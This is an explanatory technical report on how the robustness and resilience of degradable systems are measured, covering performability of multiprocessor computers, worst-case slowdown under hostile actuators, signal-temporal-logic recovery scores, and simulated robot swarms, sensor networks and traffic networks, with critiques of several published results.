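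Suppose the computer that plans routes for a delivery fleet has two processors. It plans 100 routes an hour with both and 60 with one, more than half as many because the remaining processor no longer has to share memory. Each processor runs for an average of 90 hours before failing and takes an average of 10 hours to repair, so it works 90 per cent of the time. If the processors fail and return to service independently, multiplying the share of time each spends working or failed gives the share of time spent in each combination of these states.

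| Working processors | Share of time | Routes an hour | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 100 | 81 |
| 1 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 60 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The expected output is 91.8 routes an hour, or 0.918 of full capacity. A tester who recorded the computer's output for years, through hundreds of failures, would get about the same figure from the ratio of areas.

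The average increases with both robustness and resilience. Halving the repair time to five hours raises it to 95.7. Keeping the original repair time but improving the software so that one processor can plan 80 routes an hour raises it to 95.4. A designer can therefore compare the cost of faster repairs with the cost of better degraded operation, which is difficult with separate scores for depth and recovery time.

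Some machines, such as the computer of a space probe, are never repaired. Beaudry's measure for these is the mean computation before failure. With the same two processors, the first failure comes after 45 hours on average, because either processor may fail first, and the survivor lasts another 90 hours on average. On average, the computer plans 4,500 routes with both processors and 5,400 with one, a total of 9,900 before it stops for good.

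An average does not show how output varies. A computer with one processor that plans 100 routes an hour but is out of service 8.2 per cent of the time averages 91.8 routes an hour, the same as the computer with two processors. The computer with two processors, however, stops completely only 1 per cent of the time. *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* (Meyer, 1980) proposed reporting the whole distribution. It defined performability as the probability that a system achieves each possible level of accomplishment over a stated period.

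Suppose a ten-hour shift starts with both processors working and allows no repairs, and the risk of failure is the same in every hour. The computer then has an 80 per cent chance of planning all 1,000 routes and an 89 per cent chance of planning at least 800. The expected number of routes is 956. An operator who needs 800 routes should compare designs by their chance of planning at least 800, because a design with a higher expected number may reach 800 less often.

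These results are exact for the listed states if the failure rates are right and the failures are independent. Suppose the two processors share a power supply and always fail together. The computer then runs at full capacity 90 per cent of the time and stops completely for the other 10 per cent. Its average falls only from 91.8 to 90, although it is completely down for ten times as long. An average can therefore look reassuring even if the failures are far from independent. The results also leave out any fault that nobody listed. For example, a processor that keeps running but plans routes into a river still counts as working.

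### Worst-case slowdown when actuators work against the controller

An average over random faults is of little use against an attacker or a thruster stuck at full power in the wrong direction. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) studies actuators, such as motors and thrusters, that no longer respond to the controller but keep their full strength. The controller can measure a faulty actuator's output but cannot change it.

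Bouvier and colleagues call a system resilient if it can still reach every target, whatever its faulty actuators do. Their "quantitative resilience" measures how much longer the system may take to reach a target because of the fault. The model includes no recovery, because the fault lasts until the target is reached. In this report's terms, the score therefore measures robustness: the share of normal speed that the system is guaranteed to keep during the fault.

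For a journey d, let T_N(d) be the shortest possible time for the healthy system. Let T_M(d) be the shortest time for the malfunctioning system when the faulty actuators cause as much delay as they can. The score is the smallest ratio over all journeys:

r = min over d of T_N(d) / T_M(d)

A simple example is a small craft on a straight track with five equal thrusters. Each thruster can push forwards or backwards with a strength of up to one unit, and the craft's speed in metres per second equals the sum of the pushes. If a thruster starts pushing against the intended direction, the craft loses that thruster's useful push and has to use another thruster to cancel the opposing one.

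| Hostile thrusters | Greatest guaranteed speed | Time for 30 metres | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 seconds | 1 |
| 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 10 seconds | 3/5 |
| 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 30 seconds | 1/5 |
| 3 | None | No guarantee | 0 |

With three hostile thrusters, the two healthy ones can't stop the craft from moving away from its target. With one, two or three dead thrusters instead, the craft would keep speeds of 4, 3 and 2, so each hostile thruster reduces its speed by twice as much as a dead one.

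The average and the guarantee also differ greatly here. If each thruster fails at random and works 90 per cent of the time, the craft can average 90 per cent of its full speed. One hostile thruster can hold it to 60 per cent for as long as the fault lasts. An operator would need the average to plan a year's deliveries and the 60 per cent figure to decide whether the craft can still reach a dock before a storm.

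The score is much harder to calculate for a craft that moves in several dimensions. A direct calculation has to search over every target, every way of steering the healthy system, every behaviour of the faulty actuators and every response to that behaviour. The last three of these searches cover all possible functions of time. Bouvier and colleagues prove three results that make the problem manageable:

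- **Constant pushes are enough.** Their systems are driftless, which means that they stay where they are when nothing pushes. The distance travelled depends only on the total push, so replacing a varying push with its average leads to the same place at the same time.
- **The worst fault is at full strength.** A faulty actuator causes the greatest delay by pushing at one of its limits.
- **The worst journey lies along the faulty actuator's own line of action.** This holds when there is only one faulty actuator.

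A single linear optimisation then finds λ, the greatest opposing effect that the healthy actuators can produce along that line. If u is the greatest strength of the faulty actuator, the score is (λ − u) / (λ + u). For the craft with one hostile thruster, λ is 4 and u is 1, which gives 3/5 again. If λ is no greater than u, the system has no guarantee.

How much a loss of control slows a system depends heavily on the journey. In one example, a campaign uses five media channels to move the opinions of two people, and loses control of a channel that both people trust. Moving both opinions in the same direction may then take 39.5 times as long. Moving them in opposite directions may take only 2.6 times as long, because the campaign relies on other channels for that. The score reflects only the worst journey, so it may be far too pessimistic for the journeys a system usually makes.

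### A spacecraft and a drone with eight propellers

Bouvier and colleagues also applied the method to a spacecraft with a weak engine that changes its orbit slowly. They described the thrust over one orbit as a sum of waves, 14 of which affect the average path, and treated each wave as an actuator. Losing control of any one of six of these 14 waves removes the guarantee that the spacecraft can reach every orbit. Three others have scores close to 1, so losing control of one hardly matters. The lowest positive score is 0.15, so the spacecraft may need up to 6.8 times as long to reach its target.

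They then calculated the delays for one orbit-raising manoeuvre. For two of the six waves whose loss removes the general guarantee, the manoeuvre takes at most 1.1 times as long, because this target happens to remain reachable. For five other waves, they report that it may take 151.1 times as long. If the scores are correct, this figure must be wrong, because they limit the slowdown for any manoeuvre to a factor of 6.8. Two of these five waves even have scores close to 1.

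The extended version of the study repeats the contradiction. It also uses Earth's gravity, and an object on the starting orbit would pass within about 2,200 kilometres of the planet's centre, far below the surface. The example therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence about a real spacecraft.

*Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2023) extends the earlier work to actuators that push in only one direction, as most propellers do, and to systems in which thrust sets the acceleration instead of the speed. In these acceleration-controlled systems, the distance covered by a craft that starts at rest grows with the square of time, so the new score is the square root of the old one. With one hostile thruster, the score of the craft on the track rises from 0.60 to 0.77. The journey counts as complete when the craft passes through its target, at any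 speed.

Bouvier and colleagues applied the extended method to a model of a drone with four propellers for lift and four for sideways movement. If any one propeller turns hostile, the drone may need ten times as long to reach a given turning speed and about three times as long to reach a given orientation. If a lifting propeller turns hostile and the drone has levelled out, it may need 1.8 times as long to reach a given velocity and 1.3 times as long to reach a given position. The method gives no such guarantee for velocity or position if a sideways propeller turns hostile, because only one other propeller can push against it. Having eight propellers therefore doesn't protect the drone against the failure of any one of them, because the others must be able to oppose the faulty one.

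The theory assumes that a propeller can change its thrust instantly. To measure the effect of this assumption, Bouvier and colleagues added a realistic 0.1-second lag to the model with a hostile lifting propeller. The slowdown for an upward journey changed only from 1.14 to 1.12. Their theorems do not apply to a model with a lag, so they worked out the best controls by inspection, which they did only for the upward direction.

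### Systems that drift

Most systems keep changing without control input, as when a boat moves with the current or a heated room cools. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) extends the definition to linear systems with such drift and shows that their score can only be bounded, not calculated exactly.

The reason is that the slowdown now depends on the distance of the journey as well as its direction. Suppose a current carries the craft back towards its dock, at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance from the dock in metres. From x metres out, the healthy craft needs ln(1 + x/5) seconds to return, and the craft with one hostile thruster needs ln(1 + x/3). The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.63 from one metre out and 0.69 from four metres out. It improves with distance because the current supplies more of the craft's speed farther out,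 and the hostile thruster can't weaken the current. On the way out, the current slows both craft, so the healthy one can get almost five metres from the dock, but the one with the hostile thruster isn't guaranteed to get beyond three.

This example has an exact answer because the craft moves along a line. There is no general formula for the fastest way to steer a linear system with drift, and nobody can test every starting point. Bouvier and Ornik instead use a Lyapunov function, which expresses the distance from the target as a single number. They calculate limits on how fast this number can shrink, which give upper and lower bounds on the travel times and therefore on the score.

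If the lower bound on the score is b, the malfunctioning system needs less than 1/b times as long as the healthy one. A bound of 0.25, for example, guarantees that a journey takes less than four times as long. But if one system has a bound of 0.25 and another has a bound of 0.40, the second isn't necessarily better, because the first system's true score might be 0.80.

Bouvier and Ornik also give conditions for deciding whether a system has any guarantee. The engineer first sets aside enough control to cancel anything the faulty actuators might do. If the remaining control can push in every direction, and the drift doesn't carry the system away exponentially, the system can always return to its resting point. To reach every other target, it must also have no drift that pulls it back exponentially, like the current in the example.

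With the worst-case approach, one calculation covers every target and every behaviour of the faulty actuator, including behaviour that no tester would think to try. The calculation assumes that the equations are linear, that the limits of each actuator are known, and that readings from the faulty actuator are immediate and correct. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who also falsifies the readings. The short formula applies to only one faulty actuator, and Bouvier and colleagues leave the loss of several to future work.

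The definition also lets the controller respond as though it knew in advance what the faulty actuator would do. Bouvier and colleagues defend this by arguing that the worst behaviour is a constant push, which a controller can anticipate. They concede that finding the best response to an unpredictable input would require solving an equation that is too hard in practice. Another problem is that a real collision that disables one actuator may also bend the frame or weaken the other actuators.

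### Distance from violating a requirement

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as height or speed. An STL requirement combines simple comparisons with words such as "and", "always", "eventually" and "until", and attaches time limits to the last three. A program can check whether a recorded run meets the requirement.

The program can also calculate by how much a requirement is met or missed. If a drone must always stay below 120 metres, its margin at each moment is 120 minus its height. For "always", the program takes the smallest margin in the period. A drone that climbs to 112 metres scores 8, and one that climbs to 125 metres scores −5. For "eventually", the program takes the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. For two requirements joined by "and", it takes the smaller of their scores.

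STL researchers use "robustness" for this number, the distance between a run and the boundary of the requirement, even if there was no disruption. It contains no information about recovery. A drone that rises to 125 metres scores −5 whether it stays there for one second or an hour. A variant called time robustness measures how many seconds a run could shift in time without changing the verdict, but it still produces a single number.

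### The deadline and the duration of a recovery

To grade recoveries, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the single number with a pair. The user chooses a requirement, a deadline α for meeting it again after a violation, and a duration β for which the system has to go on meeting it. If the system recovers after a time t_rec and then meets the requirement for a time t_dur, its score is

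(α − t_rec, t_dur − β)

The first number, recoverability, is the time left before the deadline when the system recovers. The second, durability, is how much longer the recovery lasts than required. Recoverability is negative if the system missed the deadline, and durability is negative if it relapsed too soon. For example, if the deadline is 5 seconds and the required duration is 20 seconds, recoverability is 5 minus the recovery time in seconds, and durability is the number of seconds the recovery lasts minus 20.

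| Run | Recovers after | Stays recovered for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 seconds | 26 seconds | (2, 6) |
| B | 6 seconds | 60 seconds | (−1, 40) |
| C | 3 seconds | 25 seconds | (2, 5) |
| D | 2 seconds | 23 seconds | (3, 3) |

Chen and colleagues rank the pairs by their signs before comparing their sizes. Each positive number counts as 1, each negative number as −1 and each zero as 0. The pair with the higher total ranks higher, so run A beats run B by 2 to 0, although B's recovery lasted more than twice as long. If the totals are equal, one pair ranks higher only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one, so run A also beats run C.

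Runs C and D cannot be ranked. D recovered one second sooner, but C stayed recovered two seconds longer, and the requirement includes no rule for weighing speed against durability. Chen and colleagues keep both pairs of values and leave the choice to the user.

A follow-up study, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this choice with a driverless car that has left its lane. Steering back sharply returns the car sooner but may make it overshoot and leave the lane again, while steering gently returns it later but keeps it there. The study uses a linear model of the car to find all the future paths that no other path beats on both how soon the car returns and how long it then stays in its lane. A separate rule then picks one of these paths for the car to follow.

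The ranking depends heavily on the deadline. With a deadline of 7 seconds instead of 5, run A scores (4, 6) and run B scores (1, 40), so A no longer beats B and the two can't be ranked. The pair also doesn't measure how severe a violation is. A car one centimetre outside its lane and a car in the path of oncoming traffic get the same score if they return to their lanes at the same moment.

For a single requirement of this kind, only the first recovery counts. Suppose a system recovers after 2 seconds, relapses a second later, and recovers again after 4 seconds, this time for half a minute. Its score is (3, −19). The second number is negative because the first recovery lasted only one of the required 20 seconds. To judge a longer run, a user can put "always" before the requirement to get the worst recoveries in a period, or "eventually" to get the best. The result is often a set of pairs,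 none of which ranks above another.

Chen and colleagues prove that a run meets the requirement if both numbers in a pair are positive and fails it if both are negative. For a requirement built from several parts, a pair with one positive and one negative number doesn't show whether the run meets the requirement, so the program has to check it directly.

### A simulated delivery drone and a simulated flock

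Chen and colleagues tested the scores on a simulated 130-second flight by a drone that delivers packages to the roofs of two neighbouring buildings. The weight of the load makes the drone spiral as it climbs, so it repeatedly comes too close to a building. They set both the deadline and the required duration to 4 seconds. The last column of the table follows from the scores and the time limits.

| Requirement | Score | What the drone did |
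|---|---|---|
| Stay below 120 metres throughout | (4, 126) | Never broke the limit |
| Start hovering at the first roof within 43 seconds, for 1 second | (0.1, 45.5) | Started after 46.9 seconds |
| Start hovering at the second roof within 65 seconds, for 3 seconds | (−0.2, 65.05) | Started after 69.2 seconds |
| Stay at least 1.5 metres from the buildings throughout | (−73.3, 48.7) | Came too close for the last time just before 77.3 seconds |

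The drone was late at both roofs, by 3.9 and 4.2 seconds, and the deadline's extra 4 seconds excused only the 3.9-second delay. The delivery requirement became true without the drone repairing anything, only because enough time had passed for the coming delivery to fall within the next 65 seconds. The width of that window also accounts for most of the large durability of 65.05 seconds, since the drone hovered at the second roof for only about 7 seconds.

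The poor score for distance from the buildings also depends on how the requirement is written. The drone must keep a safe distance for the rest of the flight, so it counts as recovered only after its last violation. When Chen and colleagues scored each violation separately and kept the worst results, one of the pairs was (−0.25, 5.8). The longest single violation lasted 4.25 seconds. Both scores are correct, but an engineer who saw only −73.3 might conclude that the drone had spent more than a minute too close to a building.

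Scoring every moment separately gave (4, −4) as the worst pair for height, although the drone never broke the height limit. This pair comes from the last moment of the recording. No data follow that moment, so the program counts a durability of zero and subtracts the required 4 seconds. Users of these scores have to discard such pairs or record for longer than the period of interest.

The other study ran a 500-second simulation of a flock of 30 simple agents that follow the Reynolds rules, a standard set of instructions for moving together like birds. In three 50-second periods, starting at 100, 250 and 400 seconds, random displacements of up to 20 metres scattered 20 of the agents. Chen and colleagues required the agents to form one connected group again within 60 seconds of any moment, and set both the deadline and the required duration to 30 seconds.

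The score for the whole requirement was (−239.3, 200.7). The flock met the requirement only from 269.3 seconds onwards, because it had earlier gone more than 60 seconds without being connected. Scoring each recovery separately gave a worst pair of (−42.7, 17.2), excluding one caused by the end of the recording. From 130.2 seconds, the agents took 72.7 seconds to form one group, then stayed together for 47.2 seconds. A similar requirement on how tightly the agents flocked gave almost the same score for the whole run, (−239.4, 200.6).

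Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking rules are resilient to repeated random disturbances. The agents did regroup each time, which supports this in the everyday sense of the word, but the flock missed the study's own deadline. Even counting from the end of the first disturbance, at 150 seconds, the flock took about 53 seconds to reconnect, and the study allowed only 30.

We can learn little about the flock from the durability of that recovery, because the group broke up at about 250 seconds, when the next disturbance began. With a longer pause between disturbances, the flock might have scored much higher. The scores also come from only one simulated flight and one simulated run of the flock, and the flock's result could have been different if other agents had been randomly chosen to scatter. The proof that the scores agree with the logic guarantees that the program scored these two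 recordings correctly, but not that another flight or flock would get the same scores.

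## Simulation experiments with self-organising systems and robot groups

In a simulation, an experimenter can get a true baseline by repeating a run from the same starting point without the fault. Any systematic difference between the two performance curves then comes from the fault. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) uses this design for four robots that divide ten targets among themselves on a 19 by 19 grid. Each numbered trial uses the same target and starting positions for every algorithm and kind of communication fault. The faults come in eight strengths, with up to 70 per cent of messages lost, so the results can show whether performance degrades gracefully.

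A simulator also contains information that the robots lack. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments*, simulated drones that watch over a disaster area and should spend the most time in the most important regions. The drones have to estimate each region's importance from noisy readings, and that importance can change abruptly. The simulator contains the true values, so it can calculate at every step how far the drones' recent visits differ from the ideal division of their time, which no one could do during a real fire.

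Kantert and colleagues tested their ratios of areas on three simulated systems, but ran a reference without the attack for only one. For the other two, they assumed a target, so those results compare performance under attack with an assumed level rather than a measured one.

### A sensor network under attack

In a wireless sensor network, battery-powered nodes relay their measurements from node to node until they reach a central node. In this simulation, an attack makes some nodes lose packets they should forward. Standard routing keeps using these nodes. Trust routing rates how reliably each node forwards packets and permanently isolates the unreliable ones. Second-chance routing also rates and isolates nodes, but occasionally tries an isolated node again once the network has settled.

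The performance measure is the share of packets that arrive, with perfect delivery as the baseline.

| Routing method | Accumulated loss | Ratio during the attack | Packets sent after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 112 | 30 per cent (printed as 70) | Back to normal |
| Trust | 13.7 | 91 per cent | 105 per time step instead of 77, permanently |
| Second-chance | 17.9 | 89 per cent | Back to normal after about 20 time steps |

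The 70 per cent printed for standard routing appears to be the share of function lost rather than kept. Kantert and colleagues calculate the other two ratios by subtracting the loss from 160 and dividing the result by 160. For standard routing this gives 48 divided by 160, or 30 per cent, and their graph also shows delivery falling to about 30 per cent. With this correction the ranking stays the same, but trust routing delivered three times as many packets as standard routing during the attack, not 1.3 times as many. The figure of 160 also doesn't match the length of the attack, which runs for 180 steps, from step 160 to step 340. Using 180 instead would give ratios of 38, 92 and 90 per cent.

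Trust routing delivers the most packets, but its energy use never returns to its earlier level. The routes around the isolated nodes are longer, so even after the attack ends, the network sends 36 per cent more packets than before the attack, and sending packets uses most of a node's battery. Second-chance routing loses a few more packets during the attack because it keeps testing bad nodes, but it finds the short routes again afterwards. Standard routing uses almost no extra energy after the attack and saves energy during it, because packets that vanish early need no further forwarding.

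The energy scores need careful interpretation. Higher values mean better performance in the ratios, so Kantert and colleagues subtract the number of packets sent from 120 and treat the remainder as performance. This gives trust routing a long-term ratio of 35 per cent, but subtracting from 150 would have given 62 per cent for the same network. They also give second-chance routing an energy loss of 1,998.6, which matches the total number of packets sent during its recovery. Only 458.6 of those packets are in excess of normal. Trust routing sends 28 extra packets per step, so its excess passes 458.6 after 17 steps and keeps growing.

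A buyer who expects permanent sabotage might accept the longer routes, while one who expects temporary faults should prefer second-chance routing. Kantert and colleagues do not settle how to combine the two measures. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) found a similar conflict with a single industrial robot that learns to sort objects from human demonstrations. Adding decision-making software helped the robot recover faster from disruptions such as darkness, but the extra computing raised its carbon dioxide emissions.

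### Bad agents in a computing grid

In the second system, software agents split large jobs into work units and process them for one another. Performance is measured by speedup, which is the time an agent would need to do its jobs alone divided by the time the jobs take in the grid. In the reference run without an attack, the speedup averages 12. The attack begins when 100 bad agents join 100 good ones. The good agents respond by rating one another and avoiding those with poor ratings.

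Kantert and colleagues compared two kinds of bad agent, averaging ten runs for each. Egoists accept every work unit and abandon 80 per cent of them after a while. Freeriders refuse all work but hand out their own. Over the first 40,000 time steps of the attack, the grid kept 73 per cent of its speedup with egoists and 97 per cent with freeriders. The good agents soon recognised and isolated the freeriders, and the speedup returned to normal before the attack ended. The egoists completed enough work to keep a tolerable reputation, so they continued to receive work units and abandon most of them.

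The number of attackers was the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the attack's strength. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, citing earlier work in which swarms tolerated robots that failed completely much better than robots that failed partially. Unlike a dead robot, which does nothing, one that reports a false position can mislead its neighbours.

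For the egoists, Kantert and colleagues tested a short attack, which ended after 40,000 steps, and a permanent one. They report a long-term ratio of 79 per cent for the short attack and 95 per cent for the permanent one, but these figures are swapped. Their graph and its caption show that the speedup returns to its old level after the short attack and settles at about 10 under the permanent one. Even with the right labels, the two figures aren't comparable, because only the 95 per cent for the short attack describes a full recovery.

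### A blocked road in a traffic network

The third system is a road network with 27 sets of traffic lights. An incident blocks one of the roads between two districts for 40 minutes. Kantert and colleagues compared lights with fixed timing, lights that adapt to the traffic, and adaptive lights that also recommend routes to drivers. They ran each version five times and used a target of 7,000 vehicles an hour as the baseline.

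| Control method | Average flow during the blockage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 5,250 vehicles an hour | 75 per cent |
| Adaptive lights | 5,534 vehicles an hour | 79 per cent |
| Adaptive lights with route advice | 6,312 vehicles an hour | 90 per cent |

Flow on the blocked road fell to zero under all three methods and recovered as soon as the road reopened. The controllers kept other traffic moving by rerouting it or giving it longer green phases. A score for the whole network shows this benefit, but someone living on the blocked road would gain little from it.

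The target raises two problems. Adaptive lights also improve traffic when no road is blocked, so part of their lead over fixed timing is unrelated to the blockage. A reference run for each method would have removed this part. The target also seems to exceed the number of vehicles in the simulation. Eight vehicles an hour travel from each of 28 places to each of the others, which makes 6,048 an hour, fewer than both the target and the flow reported with route advice. Either the demand or the method of counting must have differed from the description, so the ratios are more useful as a ranking than as shares of normal flow.

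Results for robot teams can have the same problem. In the simulated rescue missions of *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), each robot had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing permanently at every step after the first 500 seconds. Teams using the two best planning algorithms made 29,556 and 30,476 rescues, against 21,219 for a third. These two algorithms also led by a wide margin when no robots failed, so their higher counts show that they are better planners. Finding out which algorithm lost least would require comparing each one's rescues with and without failures.

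### Proportional losses and thresholds

If a team loses a fifth of its robots, it may lose a fifth of its output, or all of it, or nothing. Prorok and colleagues distinguish three ways in which robots work together, and these help to explain the difference:

- **Coordination**: robots do separate work and only avoid getting in each other's way. The output of warehouse robots that move boxes grows at best in proportion to their number.
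- **Cooperation**: robots depend on one another's help, and the team may need a minimum number. A search team may achieve little until it has enough robots to relay messages back to its base.
- **Collaboration**: robots with different abilities depend on one another. If drones map a forest and ground robots collect the targets, the task needs both kinds.

Prorok and colleagues describe what happens as a team grows. If the same relationships hold as it shrinks, performance under coordination should fall roughly in proportion to the number of robots lost. Under cooperation, it should drop suddenly once the team falls below its minimum size. Under collaboration, it should drop suddenly when the last robot with a necessary ability fails.

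*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) provides data for testing the first two predictions. Its simulated robots collect items in an arena ten metres square and carry them back to a base. In some tests, every robot knows its own position. In others, a robot can work out its position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base, and it stops moving if the chain breaks. Some arenas are open, and others have three narrow corridors between the base and the items. In the faulty robots, the motors wear out over about the first five minutes of a 15-minute run.

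O'Keeffe reports the median number of items per robot over ten runs, separately for healthy and faulty robots. Multiplying each median by the number of robots in that group gives an approximate total for the group.

| Arena and positioning | Robots | No faults | 20% faulty | 40% faulty | 60% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, own position | 10 | 100 | 82 | 58 | 50 |
| Open, chain | 10 | 100 | 82 | 64 | 42 |
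| Corridors, own position | 10 | 60 | 50 | 52 | 34 |
| Corridors, chain | 10 | 40 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Corridors, chain | 20 | 100 | 80 | 68 | 44 |

In the open arena, the loss is close to the share of faulty robots, as expected for coordination. With ten robots and both corridors and a chain, two faulty robots are enough to stop the work, an effect that neither corridors nor a chain has alone. The total number of items rises from 0 to 6 and 10 as more robots fail, but this is probably noise, because the totals come from medians of zero or one item per robot.

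Doubling the team to 20 robots removes the collapse, at least with up to 60 per cent of robots faulty. The number of healthy robots can't fully explain this. With 60 per cent faulty, the team of 20 has eight healthy robots, as does the team of ten with 20 per cent faulty, yet the larger team collects 44 items and the smaller one collects none. A robot with worn motors may still serve as a link in the chain, and the larger team has more robots in total to form one. A designer who tested only the team of 20 would have seen a nearly proportional loss and missed the threshold.

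Sensor faults harm other robots in a different way. In the open arena, when six of the ten robots have failing sensors, the healthy ones collect a median of 11 items each if they know their own positions, but only five if they depend on a chain, half as many as without faults.

Replacing failed robots can even make matters worse. In another set of tests, O'Keeffe switched off faulty robots where they stood and sent new ones from the base. Working robots had to find a way round these robots and spent longer near them, so they were more likely to break down there too and enlarge the obstacle. In the corridors, this could block the way completely. Sending robots back to the base for maintenance before they failed usually worked about as well as the best version of this replacement policy, or better, and the robots could still be repaired. The main exception was a chain of only five robots, which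 was too short for the task anyway.

Radio networks also break up when losses pass a threshold. *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) places drones with a radio range of 120 metres at random, 200 to the square kilometre, so each drone has about nine neighbours within range on average. If an attack destroys half the drones at random, the survivors have about 4.5. According to percolation theory, the mathematics of connections in random networks, a large network of this kind breaks into many small pieces at roughly this point. With a quarter destroyed, the average would be 6.8 and most survivors would still be connected.

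The surviving drones then have to move until they form one network again. The study reports the average recovery time and the share of runs in which the drones reconnect before a deadline. At some swarm sizes, an older algorithm called HERO did not reconnect the network in any run, so it has no recovery time for those sizes.

Substitution can prevent the sudden loss expected under collaboration. *MATE-BT* (2026) describes a simulated team with separate robots for rescuing victims and fighting fires. When the last rescue robot failed, the planning software gave its role to the two surviving fire robots, and the team completed the mission. The software could reassign the role only because the fire robots were also able to rescue people.

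### Groups that barely notice a loss

Some results fit none of the three patterns, because performance hardly changes when robots disappear. In *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, Leaf and Adams (2022) simulated groups of 100, 300 and 500 robots that choose the best of four sites, much as honeybees choose a nest. Scouts visit the sites and recruit others until enough of them agree. Partway through, Leaf and Adams removed a quarter or half of the robots. They ran 50 trials for each combination of conditions.

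The experiments compared a basic algorithm, which tends to favour nearby sites, with an extended one that corrects this bias by slowing recruitment for nearby sites. For both, the success rate after the loss was within seven percentage points of the rate without it. With 50 trials, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

This happened because Leaf and Adams removed robots regardless of which site they favoured. If 60 per cent of a group prefers the best site, about 60 per cent of a random half will too, so the vote comes out the same. The result would probably not hold if an attack targeted the robots favouring the best site.

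A group can also maintain its performance after a disturbance because that performance was already poor. When the best site was the farthest away, the basic algorithm chose it in 0 to 8 per cent of undisturbed trials and in 0 to 12 per cent after the loss. Its resilience score is excellent even though it almost never chose the best site. With the same layout, the extended algorithm chose the best site in 52 to 88 per cent of undisturbed trials and in 58 to 86 per cent after the loss.

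Leaf and Adams measure the probability that a group reaches its goal before a deadline and compare it with the probability for an undisturbed group. They do not measure a return to earlier performance. In the poster *Testing Resilience*, Leaf argues that returning to the earlier state can be undesirable for such tasks, because a change from that state may mean progress. For example, a group that has nearly agreed on a site should not go back to being undecided.

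Formations can appear equally insensitive to the loss of robots. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026) tests software that lets robots estimate their positions in a formation from camera images. As robots dropped out of a team of seven, the median error of the remaining robots stayed between 0.22 and 0.31 metres, and it made little difference whether the lost robot had been at the centre or the edge. But this measure covers only the remaining robots. A formation that has to surround an area may have a gap even if every remaining robot estimates its position exactly.

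### A swarm with intermittent faults

Oğuz and colleagues simulated 200 robots that follow a leader in formation. Each follower takes its position from other robots, which sometimes send wrong data. The chance of such a fault is 10 per cent per second, except between 30 and 50 seconds, when it rises to 35 per cent. In an unprotected swarm, nearly all the robots had lost the formation within 25 seconds, before the fault rate rose. In a protected swarm, robots compare data from their usual source with data from a backup path, and switch to the backup if the two disagree.

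Nearly all the protected robots held the formation until the burst. About half were lost by its end, and just over 30 remained after 100 seconds. Oğuz and colleagues describe the decline during the burst as gradual and not catastrophic, but they tested only two fault rates, too few to show how the loss grows with severity. They conclude that a "fault saturation threshold" exists but do not locate it.

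After the burst, the fault rate went back to 10 per cent, which had done almost no harm before, but the swarm kept losing robots. Position errors add up in this simulation, so the robots that survived the burst were already closer to the limit at which they counted as lost. Oğuz and colleagues plot both the number of robots in formation and the average error, but only the average error shows this, because a robot near the limit counts as in formation just like one with no error. The simulation could not have shown a full recovery, because any robot that exceeds the limit counts as lost for the rest of the run.

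Their explanation for the losses during the burst is not convincing. They argue that robots detect a larger share of faults when faults are common, but that the number of undetected faults can still stay constant or rise because so many occur. But in their own example, detection improves from 60 to 90 per cent as the fault rate rises from 10 to 35 per cent, so the rate of undetected faults falls slightly, from 4 to 3.5 per cent. Either detection was worse than this in the large swarm, or something else made the errors grow faster.

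### One large robot or many small ones

Designers often defend robot groups by pointing out that a group can keep working after losing a member. In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) tested this by dividing one large disc-shaped robot into as many as 1,000 small ones with the same total area and measuring how quickly the robots passed over every part of a square. When no robots fail and small robots are as fast as large ones, 1,000 robots cover new ground fastest at first.

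They then assumed that smaller robots break down more often. In the mild version, a robot in the group of 1,000 lasts about 150 steps on average, and that group still outperforms the single robot, but smaller groups eventually fall behind it. In the severe version, a robot in the group of 1,000 lasts about 20 steps, and the single robot overtakes groups of every size before they have covered much of the square. The advantage of using a group therefore depends on how much less reliable the smaller robots are.

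This result assumes that the single robot never fails, which favours the single robot, since in reality its failure would end the mission at once. It also assumes that the small robots move as fast as the large one, which favours the groups. In tests without failures where speed was proportional to a robot's radius, groups of all sizes covered the square equally quickly, so a group would have had no time advantage to offset breakdowns.

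### Cyber-attacks and the limits of other methods

Deliberate attacks are harder to simulate than worn motors, because an attacker chooses where to strike. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) reviews ways to assess how well a system absorbs, recovers from and adapts to cyber-attacks. The simplest is a checklist that covers hardware, information, decision-making and organisation. It helps a company prepare, but it does not provide numbers for comparing two systems or use the logs that software agents produce.

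Experts can instead estimate the probability of an attack and the damage it would cause. This is useful for new threats with no historical data, but experts tend to be overconfident and to stay too close to the first number they think of. Training can correct these biases, though it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

Simulation replaces some of these judgements with a model of the system, its attackers and the mission it supports. In one military study that Ligo and colleagues describe, an attack halved the computer system's performance but had no significant effect on measures of the mission, such as the number of flights. A tester who measured only the computers would have reported a serious loss. The blocked road in the traffic network is a similar case, since a component can stop working entirely while the larger system keeps most of its function.

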